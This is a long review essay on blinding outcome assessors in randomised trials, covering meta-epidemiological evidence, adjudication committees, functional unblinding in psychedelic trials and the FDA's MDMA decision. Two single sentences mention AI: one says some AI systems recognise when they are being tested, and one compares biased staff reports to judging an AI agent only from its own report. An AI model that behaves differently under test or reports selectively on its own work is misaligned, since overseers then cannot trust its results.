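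Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, reached a much firmer conclusion. They surveyed 41 studies, of which 34 made comparisons between trials and seven made comparisons within trials. For subjective outcomes, they reported an ROR of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) for non-blinded assessors and rated the evidence as high certainty. This figure probably comes from the within-trial studies, because it is very close to their estimates and because including MetaBLIND's 1.01 would have moved a pooled between-trial estimate closer to 1. If so, it adds confidence in the within-trial evidence but does not resolve the conflict.

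The narrowest interval comes from a study of side effects. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, compared trials only if they tested the same formulation and dose of a drug against the same type of control. They also grouped trials by features such as patients' age and whether the trial had concealed its allocation. For assessor blinding and subjective harms, the ROR was 1.01 (0.92 to 1.11), from 508 trials.

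That is only limited evidence against observer bias, because assessors often don't judge side effects. A patient tells a nurse that he has had diarrhoea, the nurse writes it down, and the blinded safety panel that later reads the note cannot undo any bias already in it. Xu and colleagues add that some trials counted as blinded may have blinded the assessment of benefits but not of harms. When patients knew their treatment, the ROR was 0.68, meaning that these trials found fewer harms from the drug. The figure was almost the same for objective harms (0.69) as for subjective ones (0.66), so it probably reflects more than what patients chose to report. For example, patients who know what they are taking may stop taking it, or the trials may differ in some other way.

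### Differences between the trials themselves

In research on strength training for older people, a large gap between trials may reveal little about assessors. *Do unblinded assessors bias muscle strength outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Liu, la Valley and Latham, 2011) compared 73 trials. The average benefit to leg strength was 0.80 standard deviations smaller in the 18 trials with blinded assessors than in the other 55 (interval 0.25 to 1.35). That gap is more than three times the average gap of 0.23 between two assessors of the same patients.

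Some of this gap may well be observer bias, since a person who measures strength can urge one group to push harder. But the gap fell to 0.65 after Liu and colleagues adjusted for just one other feature, whether the trial analysed all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to. Adjusting for more features might have reduced it further. Cochrane's *Progressive resistance strength training improves physical function in older adults*, a summary of this research, mentions blinded assessors together with attention control groups, whose members get similar attention from staff without the training. A trial without such a group counts any benefit of the attention as a benefit of the exercise. If trials without blinded assessors also tended to lack attention control groups, the comparison would attribute the effects of both shortcomings to the lack of blinding.

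This kind of confounding makes blinding look more important than it is. It is likely in MetaBLIND, where trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment and twice the odds of complete outcome data. But the distortion from concealment is probably small. Among the trials that MetaBLIND used to study assessors, poor or unclear concealment had an ROR of about 0.88. Suppose half of the blinded trials and a quarter of the non-blinded ones concealed their allocation properly, which is a threefold difference in odds. The share of trials with proper concealment would then differ by 25 percentage points, which alone would produce an ROR of 0.88 to the power of 0.25, or about 0.97.

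Adjusting for concealment moved MetaBLIND's estimate by about that much, from 1.01 to 1.04. Separate adjustments for missing data, trial size and patient blinding gave estimates between 1.02 and 1.03. The known confounders therefore cannot explain why MetaBLIND found so little bias, because adjusting for them moves the estimate further from what was expected.

Confounding can hide a real bias only if it works in the opposite direction. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest this might happen through pragmatic trials, which take almost any patient and do little to make patients stick to the treatment. These trials may blind less often and may also find smaller benefits, because more of their patients stop the treatment or were never likely to respond. Biased assessors could then raise the measured benefit in non-blinded trials to the level found in blinded ones.

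The effect would have to be large to hide the within-trial average of 0.71 completely. If the true odds ratio were 0.60 in blinded trials, it would have to be about 0.85 in non-blinded trials of the same treatment, which is roughly a third of the benefit on the logarithmic scale. Hiding a bias of 0.86 would require a true odds ratio of about 0.70 in the non-blinded trials, which is easier to believe.

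### Wrong labels and lost blinding

Trial reports often leave out who was blinded, so researchers have to guess. MetaBLIND classed only 6% of trials as unclear, but many of its other labels were inferences. If a report of a drug trial mentioned a placebo and called the trial double-blind, MetaBLIND counted patients, staff and assessors as blinded unless the report stated otherwise. If a report mentioned neither placebos nor blinding, it counted everyone as non-blinded. MetaBLIND planned to repeat the analysis using only trials with explicit information about blinding, but too few meta-analyses contained such trials.

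Mislabelled trials make the two groups more alike and move the ROR towards 1. If a quarter of the trials in each group had the wrong label, the true difference would be halved on the logarithmic scale, and an ROR of 0.71 would appear as 0.84. Even this high error rate would leave the ROR just outside MetaBLIND's interval.

Assessors who work out during a trial which patients received which treatment dilute the difference in the same way, because a trial classed as blinded then has non-blinded assessors. If this happened in half of the blinded trials, it too would turn 0.71 into 0.84. Both problems together would give 0.92, well inside the interval. But assessors in the within-trial studies could also work out the treatments, and the average there was still 0.71. Lost blinding therefore explains the conflict only if it was more common in MetaBLIND's trials than in trials that employed a second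 assessor specifically so that one assessor would stay blind, which is plausible but which nobody has shown.

### Which trials enter the comparison

A meta-analysis can be used to estimate the effect of blinding assessors only if some of its trials blinded them and others did not. This excludes topics where no trials are blinded. It also excludes topics where all trials are blinded because everyone considers it essential, and these may be where knowing the treatment would bias assessments the most. Among the remaining topics, reviewers may be more willing to combine blinded and non-blinded trials when their results are similar.

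Selection can also occur within a topic. Pitre and colleagues note that investigators may be more likely to blind when their question is sensitive to bias. Others may leave assessors unblinded because they have a strict protocol with little room for opinion. The unblinded trials would then be less biased than the blinded trials would have been without blinding.

MetaBLIND also covers a very different mix of treatments from the within-trial studies. Of its 46 meta-analyses on assessor blinding, 25 concerned drugs and only one concerned surgery. Most of the trials in the 2012 within-trial review tested surgery or another procedure, and the 2025 update found more bias in trials of treatments other than drugs. About two fifths of MetaBLIND's 397 trials measured outcomes that the investigators rated as low in subjectivity, such as heart rate and lung function, which leave assessors little to decide.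 Only a fifth measured highly subjective outcomes, which made up most of the 2025 within-trial analysis.

MetaBLIND did not find bias in its highly subjective outcomes, where the estimate was 1.10, so a difference in outcomes is a less convincing explanation. The difference in treatments is still a plausible one, because a surgeon who judges the result of his own operation has more reason to see success than a doctor who measures the effect of someone else's drug.

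### Chance, and biases that cancel

MetaBLIND's interval for assessors runs from 0.86 to 1.18, so its data are about as compatible with an exaggeration of 14% as with a similar distortion in the other direction. Pitre and colleagues treat a 10% change in an odds ratio as enough to matter, because most treatments have modest effects. The interval includes changes larger than that, so MetaBLIND has not shown that assessor blinding is unimportant.

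Imprecision is a weaker explanation for the gap between 1.01 and the within-trial 0.71. If both methods were estimating the same quantity, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The probability rises to about 7% for MetaBLIND's highly subjective outcomes, because that estimate comes from eight meta-analyses and has a wide interval, from 0.75 to 1.63. Chance could therefore explain much of the disagreement about these outcomes, which matter most here, though a gap this large would still be unlikely.

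Another possibility is that both results are right. The average bias across medicine could be close to zero while some settings have a large bias and others have none or a bias towards the control. The retinitis trials, where assessors favoured the established drip over the new tablet, show that such reversals occur. If bias often differed this much between settings, RORs should vary considerably between meta-analyses. MetaBLIND estimated the standard deviation between meta-analyses at 0.09 on the logarithmic scale. About 95% of meta-analyses would then have average RORs between 0.85 and 1.20, so an average as low as 0.71 would be rare. But the upper end of the interval around that estimate is 0.31, which would widen the range to between 0.55 and 1.85.

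Biases in different directions should also make the results of non-blinded trials more scattered than those of blinded trials. Savović and colleagues found a marked increase in scatter for subjective outcomes in trials without double blinding. MetaBLIND found hardly any increase in trials without blinded assessors, and under a different statistical model the blinded trials looked more scattered, if anything. Its investigators consider the question open because the estimates were very imprecise.

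### Is blinding overrated?

There is a reasonable case that blinding assessors makes little difference on average. MetaBLIND's result agrees with earlier reviews, which found four between-trial studies of assessor blinding, none showing much effect. Later studies of physiotherapy and dentistry also found little or no effect. The within-trial evidence comes from a rare kind of trial, which investigators may choose when they already suspect their colleagues' judgement. Blinding also costs money, complicates a trial and can put patients off joining. If its average benefit is close to zero, a trial may do better to spend the money on more patients or to test the treatment as doctors will actually use it.

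The case for blinding rests mainly on the quality of the evidence. When two assessors judge the same patients, differences between trials cannot create or hide the bias. They can when researchers compare separate trials, and wrong labels and lost blinding both make those comparisons more likely to miss the bias. Pitre and colleagues liken non-blinded trials to non-randomised studies, which often agree with randomised trials but which doctors still trust less because nobody can tell in advance which ones will mislead. Non-blinded trials have the same problem as long as researchers cannot say where bias is likely. Moustgaard and colleagues, who had not expected their result, recommend that trials keep blinding where they can until someone has replicated the study.

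The two kinds of study partly answer different questions. MetaBLIND deserves considerable weight on how far a typical non-blinded trial in a Cochrane review is wrong, which is probably not very far. Its results would easily fit a true average of 0.86, after some dilution by wrong labels and lost blinding. The within-trial studies are the ones to rely on for whether an assessor with a preference will record what they hope to see in a doubtful case. They show that this happens and that the effect can be large. An average effect near zero across medicine gives little reassurance about an assessor who has a strong reason to favour one result.

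### What a decisive study would need

The obvious remedy is to randomize which assessments are blinded. Pitre and colleagues recommend studies within trials, which use an ongoing trial to test a way of running trials. A host trial could randomly assign each patient to an assessor who knows the treatment or to one who does not. Both assessors would need the same training and examination method, since differences in method weaken many existing within-trial comparisons. The host trials would have to be ordinary ones from many specialties, including surgery, rather than trials whose investigators already worried about bias.

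Such a project would need about 22,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ROR of 0.86, assuming that the ROR is the same in every trial and that half of all patients have the bad outcome. If both assessors judged every patient and agreed on 78% of them, as in the 2012 review, about 4,900 patients would be enough. Variation in bias between trials would raise both numbers.

Double assessment is cheaper, but it might make the non-blinded assessors more careful than usual. Researchers could test this by using double assessment in most trials and separate assessment in some. They should also ask every assessor beforehand which treatment they expect to do better, to see whether bias follows their expectations. Asking the blinded assessors afterwards which treatment they think each patient received would help show how much of the difference between blinded and non-blinded assessments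 was hidden by failures of blinding.

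## How trials keep assessors from knowing the treatment

Trials must hide the treatment from the assessor. They must also keep anyone who knows the treatment from shaping the evidence the assessor sees, because a blinded committee cannot correct a biased summary, as Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*. Most of the methods trialists use are better at hiding the treatment than at protecting the evidence.

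### Assessors from outside the treating team

The simplest method is to choose an assessor who has no part in treating the patients. In the wound dressing trial, this might be a nurse from another ward. Such an assessor did not see the treatment and has no personal stake in it. But the assessor can still learn which treatment patients had from what they say, from a scar that shows which operation they had, or from their medical notes, which usually name the treatment.

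*Reporting Methods of Blinding in Randomized Trials Assessing Nonpharmacological Treatments* (Boutron, Guittet and colleagues, 2007) covers 123 reports that describe how blinding was done in trials of surgery, devices, rehabilitation and other non-drug treatments. In 13 of the trials, investigators asked patients not to tell the assessor which treatment they had received. In four, they covered scars with a hat or a sham dressing. Covering a scar suits trials where the assessor judges something other than the wound, such as how the patient moves.

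Surgeons can also avoid creating the clue. In *Randomized clinical trial of medial unicompartmentel versus total knee arthroplasty*, which compares partial with total knee replacement, every patient gets the same cut down the middle of the knee. Under the protocol of *The clinical and cost-effectiveness of elective primary total knee replacement*, a trial of resurfacing the kneecap, surgeons write operation notes that do not reveal the treatment. The researchers who follow up the patients stay out of the operating theatre and have no access to knee X-rays.

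Talking therapies leave no visible mark, but the assessor usually has to interview the patient, who may reveal the treatment. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 trials from leading psychiatry journals and found descriptions of how assessors were kept blind in 27. In 16, investigators tried to stop patients from revealing their treatment, often by reminding them before each interview not to mention it. Eleven replaced any assessor who had learned a patient's treatment. Nine controlled what team members told each other, for example by having assessors leave meetings before the discussion turned to treatment. Eight assigned blinded and unblinded roles to different people, and six restricted access to records. In 12, investigators recorded accidental unblinding or asked assessors to guess the treatment,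 which helps detect lost blinding but does not prevent it.

A scripted interview also helps, because the assessor cannot question one group harder than the other. Patients may still mention something they learned in therapy, though. In one of O'Keeffe's trials, a separate, unblinded researcher asked the questions whose answers would have revealed the treatment. In two other trials, researchers recorded the interviews so that a new assessor could score an edited copy if the first one learned which treatment the patient had received.

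### Photographs, recordings and altered X-rays

A trial can send pictures or recordings to assessors elsewhere, after staff have removed names and other identifying details. These assessors never meet the patient or see the medical notes, but they still see any trace of the treatment in the image, and they depend on whoever took it. Boutron and colleagues found nine trials that used video, sound recordings or photographs in this way, and 13 that used central readings of tests such as X-rays of blood vessels.

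When images reveal the treatment, investigators can hide the study's purpose from the assessors instead. One of the trials tested whether breastfeeding eases newborns' pain during a medical procedure. Two observers scored the babies' pain from video, which could hardly hide whether a baby was breastfeeding, but they did not know what the trial was about. The investigators had told the observers that the aim was to test how well their scores agreed in four situations.

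A full recording gives the assessor more independence than a written summary. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* describes a stroke trial in nine European countries. Central assessors scored disability from a video or audio recording for 98% of surviving patients. Their scores differed from the local ones in 25.8% of cases, but the two sets of scores gave similar estimates of the treatment effect. In an earlier stroke trial, MR CLEAN, an investigator who was not formally blinded interviewed the patients and wrote a report for a blinded committee. Local and central scores agreed more often in that trial, perhaps because a short report leaves less to interpret. But a committee that reads only the interviewer's report misses whatever the interviewer left out, so the closer agreement doesn't mean the blinding was better.

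X-rays are a harder case because metal implants show up clearly. The protocol of *Robot-assisted partial knee replacement versus standard total knee replacement (RoboKnees)* provides for an independent assessor but states that this person cannot be blinded, because the image shows which operation the patient had. Karanicolas, Bhandari and colleagues (2009), in *Radiographs of hip fractures were digitally altered to mask surgeons*, tried to solve this problem for hip fractures fixed with one of two types of screw. They altered the images using three techniques, and 50 surgeons each judged 32 X-rays per technique.

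| Technique | Surgeon named the right screw | Surgeon answered "don't know" | Right answers among those who guessed | Images much harder to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | 14.9% | 72.3% | 54% | 28.0% |
| Subtraction | 26.9% | 48.4% | 52% | 9.7% |
| Overlay | 22.1% | 52.8% | 47% | 6.9% |

The surgeons who guessed which of the two types of screw had been used were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. The altered X-rays still showed enough of the bone for surgeons to judge how well its parts lined up. Their ratings agreed almost as well as on unaltered X-rays, with an intraclass correlation of 0.55 to 0.57 compared with 0.60. More surgeons gave up guessing with blackout than with any other alteration, but blackout also made more images hard to rate.

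### Outcomes that need little judgement

Trials can also use an outcome that an assessor can hardly influence, such as death from any cause. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined 152 open trials, in which at least some of the people involved knew the treatments. Death was the main outcome in 26 of them (17%), compared with 6% of double-blind trials. Investigators who could not blind their trials may have chosen this outcome because assessors can hardly influence it.

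The cause of death is harder to record reliably than death itself. In one large stroke trial, local doctors and a central committee agreed in only 88% of cases on whether a patient had died of cardiovascular disease, cancer or something else. And for many treatments, death is the wrong outcome to measure, however reliably doctors can record it. A trial of wound dressings, for example, has to measure whether wounds heal.

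### Adjudication committees and central review

Large trials often send possible heart attacks, strokes and similar events to an adjudication committee, a group of specialists who decide whether each event meets the trial's definition. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in seven trials sponsored by the drug company Novartis. When a local doctor reported a death or a hospital admission for heart failure, the committee received documents about it. Two experts reviewed them independently. If they disagreed, the whole committee discussed the case, and its chair broke any tie.

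Cancer trials use a similar arrangement, called blinded independent central review, for tumour scans. Many of these trials measure progression-free survival, the time until the cancer clearly grows or the patient dies. A local doctor who judges a scan may know both the treatment and how ill the patient feels, and often has no formal training in radiology. Central reviewers, who do not know the treatment, read the scans from all hospitals by the same rules.

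Several studies have compared committees' verdicts with those of local doctors. *Evaluating the benefit of event adjudication of cardiovascular outcomes* (Pogue, Walter and Yusuf, 2009) covered ten trials with 95,038 people and over 9,000 events. The ratio of the odds ratios from the two sets of verdicts was 1.00 (0.97 to 1.02), so on average the committees did not change the estimated treatment effect. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a 2016 review of 47 trials with 275,078 patients, also found an average ratio of 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04).

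We can learn little about observer bias from these averages, because most of the local doctors did not know the treatments either. The doctors were blind in 35 of the 47 trials in Cochrane's review, and few of the trials that Pogue and colleagues studied lacked blinding. When local doctors are blind, a committee mainly corrects mistakes that are equally common in both groups. Suppose that doctors report 200 events in the treated group and 250 in an equally large control group, and the committee rejects 30% of each. The counts fall to 140 and 175, but the treated group still has 0.8 times as many events as the control group.

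The heart failure trials, all double-blind, show this on a large scale. The committees confirmed between 62% and 88% of the reported hospital admissions for heart failure, depending on the trial, yet the estimated treatment effects were much the same whether they were based on the original reports or the committees' verdicts. It is also unclear whether the committees were right. In one trial, 37% of patients with a confirmed admission later died, as did 36% of those whose admission the committee had rejected. Wandel and colleagues note that a committee may reject a real event because documents are missing.

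Mistakes in classifying outcomes are much more likely to change a trial's result when they favour one group. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reports simulations based on five stroke trials. Misclassifying about 2% to 6% of participants in a way that depended on their treatment was enough to change a trial's result. When mistakes were unrelated to treatment, a simulated trial of 5,000 patients could misclassify almost 65% of its events before the result changed. But in the real stroke trials they reviewed, adjudication committees never changed the conclusion, even where local doctors knew the treatments. Committees also cost about £2,300 for each verdict they changed, and more than £100,000 in total in two of nine trials. Godolphin and colleagues therefore consider them most worthwhile when local assessors cannot be blind.

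In *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared assessments by local doctors and central reviewers, using only cancer trials in which patients and doctors knew the treatment. The hazard ratio for progression-free survival was on average 5% lower when based on the local doctors' assessments (ratio 0.95, 0.91 to 0.98, from 92 reports), so local doctors favoured the new drug slightly. They found no difference in the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank enough to count as a response (ratio 1.00, 0.91 to 1.09, from 74 reports). Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials*.

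A bias of 5% is far smaller than the average of 29% for subjective outcomes in the within-trial studies. Detailed rules for measuring tumours may be one reason. Missing results may be another, since only 92 of the 149 reports in which both kinds of assessor judged progression-free survival gave usable results from both. Funada and colleagues suspect that sponsors tend not to publish both sets of results when they disagree. They sent 121 emails asking for missing data, and one author supplied enough.

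Leniency towards all patients does little harm when a trial compares two groups, because it largely cancels out in the comparison. A trial without a control group has no such comparison. In these trials, local doctors report higher response rates than central reviewers, according to *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*.

### Cases that the committee never sees

Even a committee that can overrule reports cannot rule on an event that nobody reported. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group and the treatment does nothing, so 100 patients in each group have a heart attack. The local staff know who got the treatment and believe in it, so they are slower to suspect a heart attack in a treated patient. The fully blinded committee confirms 90% of the cases it receives from each group.

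| | New treatment | Control | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks that occurred | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Heart attacks that staff reported | 70 | 90 | 0.76 |
| Heart attacks that the committee confirmed | 63 | 81 | 0.76 |

The committee's result is as biased as the staff's, so a study that compared the two would find an ROR of 1.00, which could be mistaken for proof that the staff were fair. When unblinded staff choose the cases, close agreement with a committee is therefore weak evidence that the result is unbiased. Anyone who judges an AI agent's work only from the agent's own report has the same problem.

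Cochrane's review contains a hint that this matters in practice. In ten trials, committees judged events that unblinded staff had identified. The ROR was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27), which gave no sign that the staff had favoured the treatment more than the committees did. In two other trials, committees judged events found independently of the unblinded staff, and the ROR was 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12). An ROR below 1 is what we would expect if the staff were biased and had not influenced the committees. The ROR varied more between Cochrane's groups of trials than chance would usually produce (P = 0.03), but two trials are very little evidence.

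A dispute over RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, also centred on unreported events. Doctors and patients knew who was taking the drug, and the trial had found no significant increase in harm to the heart. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided to have the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, commission an independent review of the patient records. According to MDedge, a medical news site, an official said the aim was to catch events that "might have not been properly referred to the adjudication committee".

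Researchers at Duke University did the review and confirmed the original finding. According to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*, one FDA reviewer said that the few additional events did not change the result and that he saw no convincing evidence of manipulation. Another called the data completely unreliable, according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* blog. The cardiologist Steven Nissen, a critic of the drug, objected on the same blog that GlaxoSmithKline had supplied the files and that Duke could judge only what it received. The review makes a large number of hidden events less likely, but no later committee can fully reconstruct what unblinded staff failed to notice or write down.

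Godolphin and colleagues found three ways of choosing which cases committees review in stroke trials. Some committees review only the events that local doctors report, some add other cases, and some review every participant. Reviewing every participant prevents staff from selecting the cases, but it costs more and still relies on the records that staff keep.

Central review of tumour scans has a related weakness, because an unblinded doctor's decision can still affect the blinded result. A local doctor may decide that a patient's cancer has grown and change the treatment, while the central reviewers see no growth on the same scan. If the trial then stops scanning the patient, the reviewers can only record that the cancer had not grown by that date. Statisticians call this informative censoring, because the patients who are no longer scanned are probably the ones whose cancer was about to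 grow.

### How often trials blind their assessors

In 2015, Kahan and colleagues examined 152 open trials from four leading medical journals. In 125 of them, somebody had to assess the main outcome. Only 33 of these (26%) reported a blinded assessor, while 28 had unblinded assessors and 64 (51%) did not report whether the assessor was blinded. Independent assessors were blinded far more often (15 of 21 trials) than clinicians (6 of 25) or patients (1 of 22). Open trials had more need of independent assessors than double-blind trials did, but were no more likely to use them.

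Assessor blinding appears much more common in O'Keeffe's psychological trials, where 44 of the 52 (85%) reported it, though 17 of those 44 did not explain how they maintained it. In 22 of the 44, however, the main outcome was a questionnaire that patients or their parents filled in themselves. People in such trials generally know which therapy they received, so blinding the researcher who collects the form helps little. Blinding the assessor matters most in the 18 trials where an assessor rated the patient, and all 18 reported doing so.

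*Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* (Brown, Msaouel and colleagues, 2025) covers 237 phase III cancer trials whose main outcome was the time until the cancer grew. Blinded central review supplied the main result in 111 (47%), including 72 of the 132 trials in which doctors and patients knew the treatment. Another 50 trials did not make clear who had judged the scans or whether the assessors were blinded.

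Part of the explanation is practical. In *Navigating blinding challenges in complex intervention trials*, Yonis, Dean and colleagues (2025) surveyed 63 UK researchers in 2022 about trials of treatments with many interacting parts, such as rehabilitation programmes. Two thirds considered blinded assessment a reasonable option for these trials, and about half named limited resources as the main obstacle. Two thirds also said their organisation had no specific recommendations on blinding. People who answer a survey about blinding may take it more seriously than most researchers do. Yonis and colleagues also cite a review of 103 trials in which 22% reported blinded assessors, though the reviewers judged that about 66% could have had them.

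### When blinding is impossible

Sometimes no suitable assessor can be blinded. The 2014 paper by Kahan and colleagues describes two British trials that dealt with this by changing the outcome they measured or how they assessed it.

The first, TRIGGER, compared two policies for when to give blood transfusions to patients bleeding from the stomach or upper gut. Each hospital followed one policy for all its patients, so every doctor there knew it. The main outcome was further bleeding, which can start at any hour, so doctors from other hospitals could not always be there to assess it. Equipment for photographing the bleeding was not always available at night, and a committee would have had to rely on notes written by unblinded doctors.

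The investigators therefore narrowed the definition of further bleeding. Doctors often diagnose it from signs such as vomited blood or a sudden fall in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In TRIGGER, it counted only if someone saw active bleeding during an internal camera examination, surgery or radiology. Haemoglobin alone would have been an objective measure, but it can lag behind the bleeding and so miss serious blood loss. The definition left little room for opinion about what a doctor had seen. But a doctor who knew the transfusion policy still decided which patients to examine, and a few patients may have been too ill for the procedure.

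The second trial, TAPPS, compared two ways of treating fluid that had collected around the lungs because of cancer. The outcome was whether a patient needed another procedure to drain the fluid. A committee could not remove bias by reviewing this outcome afterwards, because it could only confirm whether the patient had had the procedure, and the bias would lie in the doctor's decision to order it. Giving that decision to a blinded doctor might have deterred clinicians who wanted a say in their own patients' care.

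In TAPPS, the patient's own doctor could order drainage alone if an X-ray showed fluid in at least a third of the space around the lung. With less fluid, a second doctor who did not know the treatment had to agree, and if the two disagreed, the chief investigator, who was also blind, decided. Keeping the second doctor blind and available took extra work. The rule also guarded against unnecessary procedures better than missed ones, because a doctor who knew the treatment could still choose not to order drainage for a patient with enough fluid to allow it.

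## Why blinding fails and how the failure is measured

An assessor who is not supposed to know which treatment a patient received may still work it out. Monaghan and colleagues cite analyses of trials in leading medical journals that suggest blinding succeeds perhaps less than half the time. That figure is uncertain because few trials check. *Risk of bias in randomized clinical trials on psychedelic medicine* (Hovmand, 2023) states that reports of psychiatric trials rarely evaluate or discuss blinding. Unblinding, the loss of blinding, often happens without anyone breaking a rule, because the treatment leaves clues.

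### How people find out

A placebo has to match the drug in every way people can notice. *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments* describes a trial of zinc for the common cold in which patients could recognise the zinc by its taste and aftertaste. Side effects are harder to match than taste. A patient whose mouth goes dry will suspect that the pill contains the drug, and so will a doctor who hears about it.

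Surgery can leave a scar or an implant, and a dressing that hides a scar works only while patients wear it.

Appointments and paperwork can also reveal which treatment a patient is getting. If only one of two drugs requires blood tests and dose changes, anyone who sees the appointment list can tell who is taking it. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* suggests that a central office adjust the doses and that trials send out sham test results for the other group. It also warns against labelling all of a group's treatments with the same code. If every bottle of the drug is labelled A and every bottle of placebo B, a doctor who has to look up one patient's treatment in an emergency learns every patient's. Giving each patient a separate code prevents this.

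Some people in blinded trials deliberately try to find out who is getting which treatment, and some AI systems can likewise recognise when they are being tested. Monaghan and colleagues mention researchers who compared pills or read restricted notes, and patients who met on social media and pooled their clues. *Implications for blinding in clinical trials with THC-containing cannabinoids* reports interviews with 53 participants in a trial of nabiximols, a cannabis-based medicine. One woman had twice tested her urine during treatment for THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, and three other participants had tested theirs after treatment ended. These numbers may be too low, because two men denied testing themselves after earlier telling staff they had.

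Patients can pass on what they know to the assessor. The protocol of *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for the treatment of resistant major depressive disorder (PsiDeR)* therefore uses raters from outside the immediate study team and requires them to ask patients not to discuss anything that might reveal which treatment they think they had. Patients record their guess on an electronic scale instead.

A treatment can also become obvious because it works. If a wound that has been open for months closes within a week, the patient and the doctor will probably conclude that the patient got the new dressing. No precaution can hide that clue, because the assessor has to see the outcome to record it.

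### When the assessor is blind but the patient is not

An assessor can measure a wound without asking the patient anything, but to rate depression, the assessor has to ask about sleep, appetite and mood, so the rating can be only as unbiased as the patient's answers.

Suppose that a drug does nothing for depression, but all patients can tell whether they got it. Patients on the drug expect to recover and give answers that lower their depression score by 4 points. Patients on placebo are disappointed and give answers that raise their score by 2 points. An interviewer who doesn't know which patients got the drug and scores every answer correctly will record a difference of 6 points in favour of the drug.

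Part of the 6 points may reflect a real change in patients' condition, since a hopeful patient may sleep better and a disappointed one may feel worse. That part would be performance bias. The rest would be a change only in how patients describe themselves, which an interviewer cannot distinguish from a real change.

Patients' knowledge of which treatment they received may well bias results more than assessors' knowledge does. Monaghan and colleagues cite a review by Hróbjartsson and others in which treatments looked 0.56 standard deviations better in patients' own reports when patients were not blinded. When assessors who scored outcomes on a scale were not blinded, the difference was 0.23. The two figures come from different sets of trials, so the comparison is rough, but a trial that blinds only its assessors may leave the larger source of bias in place.

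### Psychedelic trials

Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin and LSD cause intense changes in perception that can last for hours. Nearly everyone who takes a full dose notices, and so does anyone sitting with them. Researchers call it functional unblinding when a drug's effects reveal the treatment even though nobody has disclosed it.

*Psychedelics ‘promising but not prime time,’ say researchers* (Giroday, 2026) describes a review of 112 randomised trials led by Diana Orsini and Josh Rosenblat at the University of Toronto. Only 33 of the trials checked whether blinding worked. In those trials, blinding failed for more than 90% of participants in trials of psilocybin, LSD and ayahuasca, and for up to 85% in placebo-controlled trials of MDMA. *Virtual reality and psychedelics* reports that in a trial of psilocybin for alcohol use disorder, 93.6% of participants correctly named their treatment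 for the first session and 94.7% for the second.

*Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression* reports a small trial in which both the participants and the blinded rater guessed who had received psilocybin. The control group took niacin, a vitamin that makes the skin flush. A year later, 32 of the 33 participants who answered guessed their treatment correctly, and their average confidence was at least 9 out of 10. The rater guessed correctly for 27 of 34 participants on day 8 and for about the same number after a year.

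It is unclear how the rater knew. Participants may have accidentally revealed their treatment, or the rater may have assumed that those who had improved had taken psilocybin. The second explanation fits day 8 better than the end of the year, when depression scores no longer differed significantly between the groups. But the rater might have formed an impression early on and kept it.

### The MDMA decision

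In 2024 the FDA had to decide how much such unblinding mattered when it reviewed Lykos Therapeutics' application to market MDMA, taken alongside psychotherapy, as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. In the two main trials, MDMA improved symptom scores by 9 and 12 points more than placebo. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the FDA and Lykos had agreed that the smallest meaningful difference was about 10 points. If bias accounted for just over 2 points of the improvement, the drug's own effect would have been below that threshold in both trials. In a briefing document that Public Citizen quotes, FDA staff wrote that the likely expectation bias "cannot be discounted while it also cannot be quantified".

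In June 2024 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers to consider functional unblinding, how long the benefit lasted and what the psychotherapy contributed, according to the agenda in FDA's *Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024). The committee voted against the treatment, and members who thought the data did not show that it worked cited functional unblinding, as Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA committee concerned about bias votes no on psychedelic in PTSD* reports. Lykos replied that there was "a very low likelihood" that unblinding could adequately explain the effect, according to the trade publication Clinical Trials Arena. The trials' data could not settle the matter, because almost no participants took MDMA without realizing it.

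The FDA rejected Lykos's application for MDMA on 9 August 2024 and published its letter on 4 September 2025 (HCPLive, 2025). Psychedelic Alpha's *FDA Publishes Lykos Therapeutics’ MDMA Complete Response Letter (CRL)* lists three reasons from the letter other than unblinding, which many accounts give as the reason for the rejection. Lykos had not recorded "positive" side effects such as euphoria, it had too little evidence that the benefit lasted, and its choice of participants might have biased the results, partly because many had used MDMA before. The FDA asked for a new trial that would minimise bias. Previous users are also a problem for blinding, because they are probably better at recognising the drug and may expect more from it.

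### What regulators and sponsors did next

In July 2026 the FDA issued final guidance on psychedelic trials. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Clinical Trial Design for Psychedelic Drug Development* (2026), the guidance recommends central raters who do not know which treatment each patient received, and questionnaires that ask patients and investigators to guess it. It also recommends asking patients what they expect from the treatment, before random assignment and again at the end.

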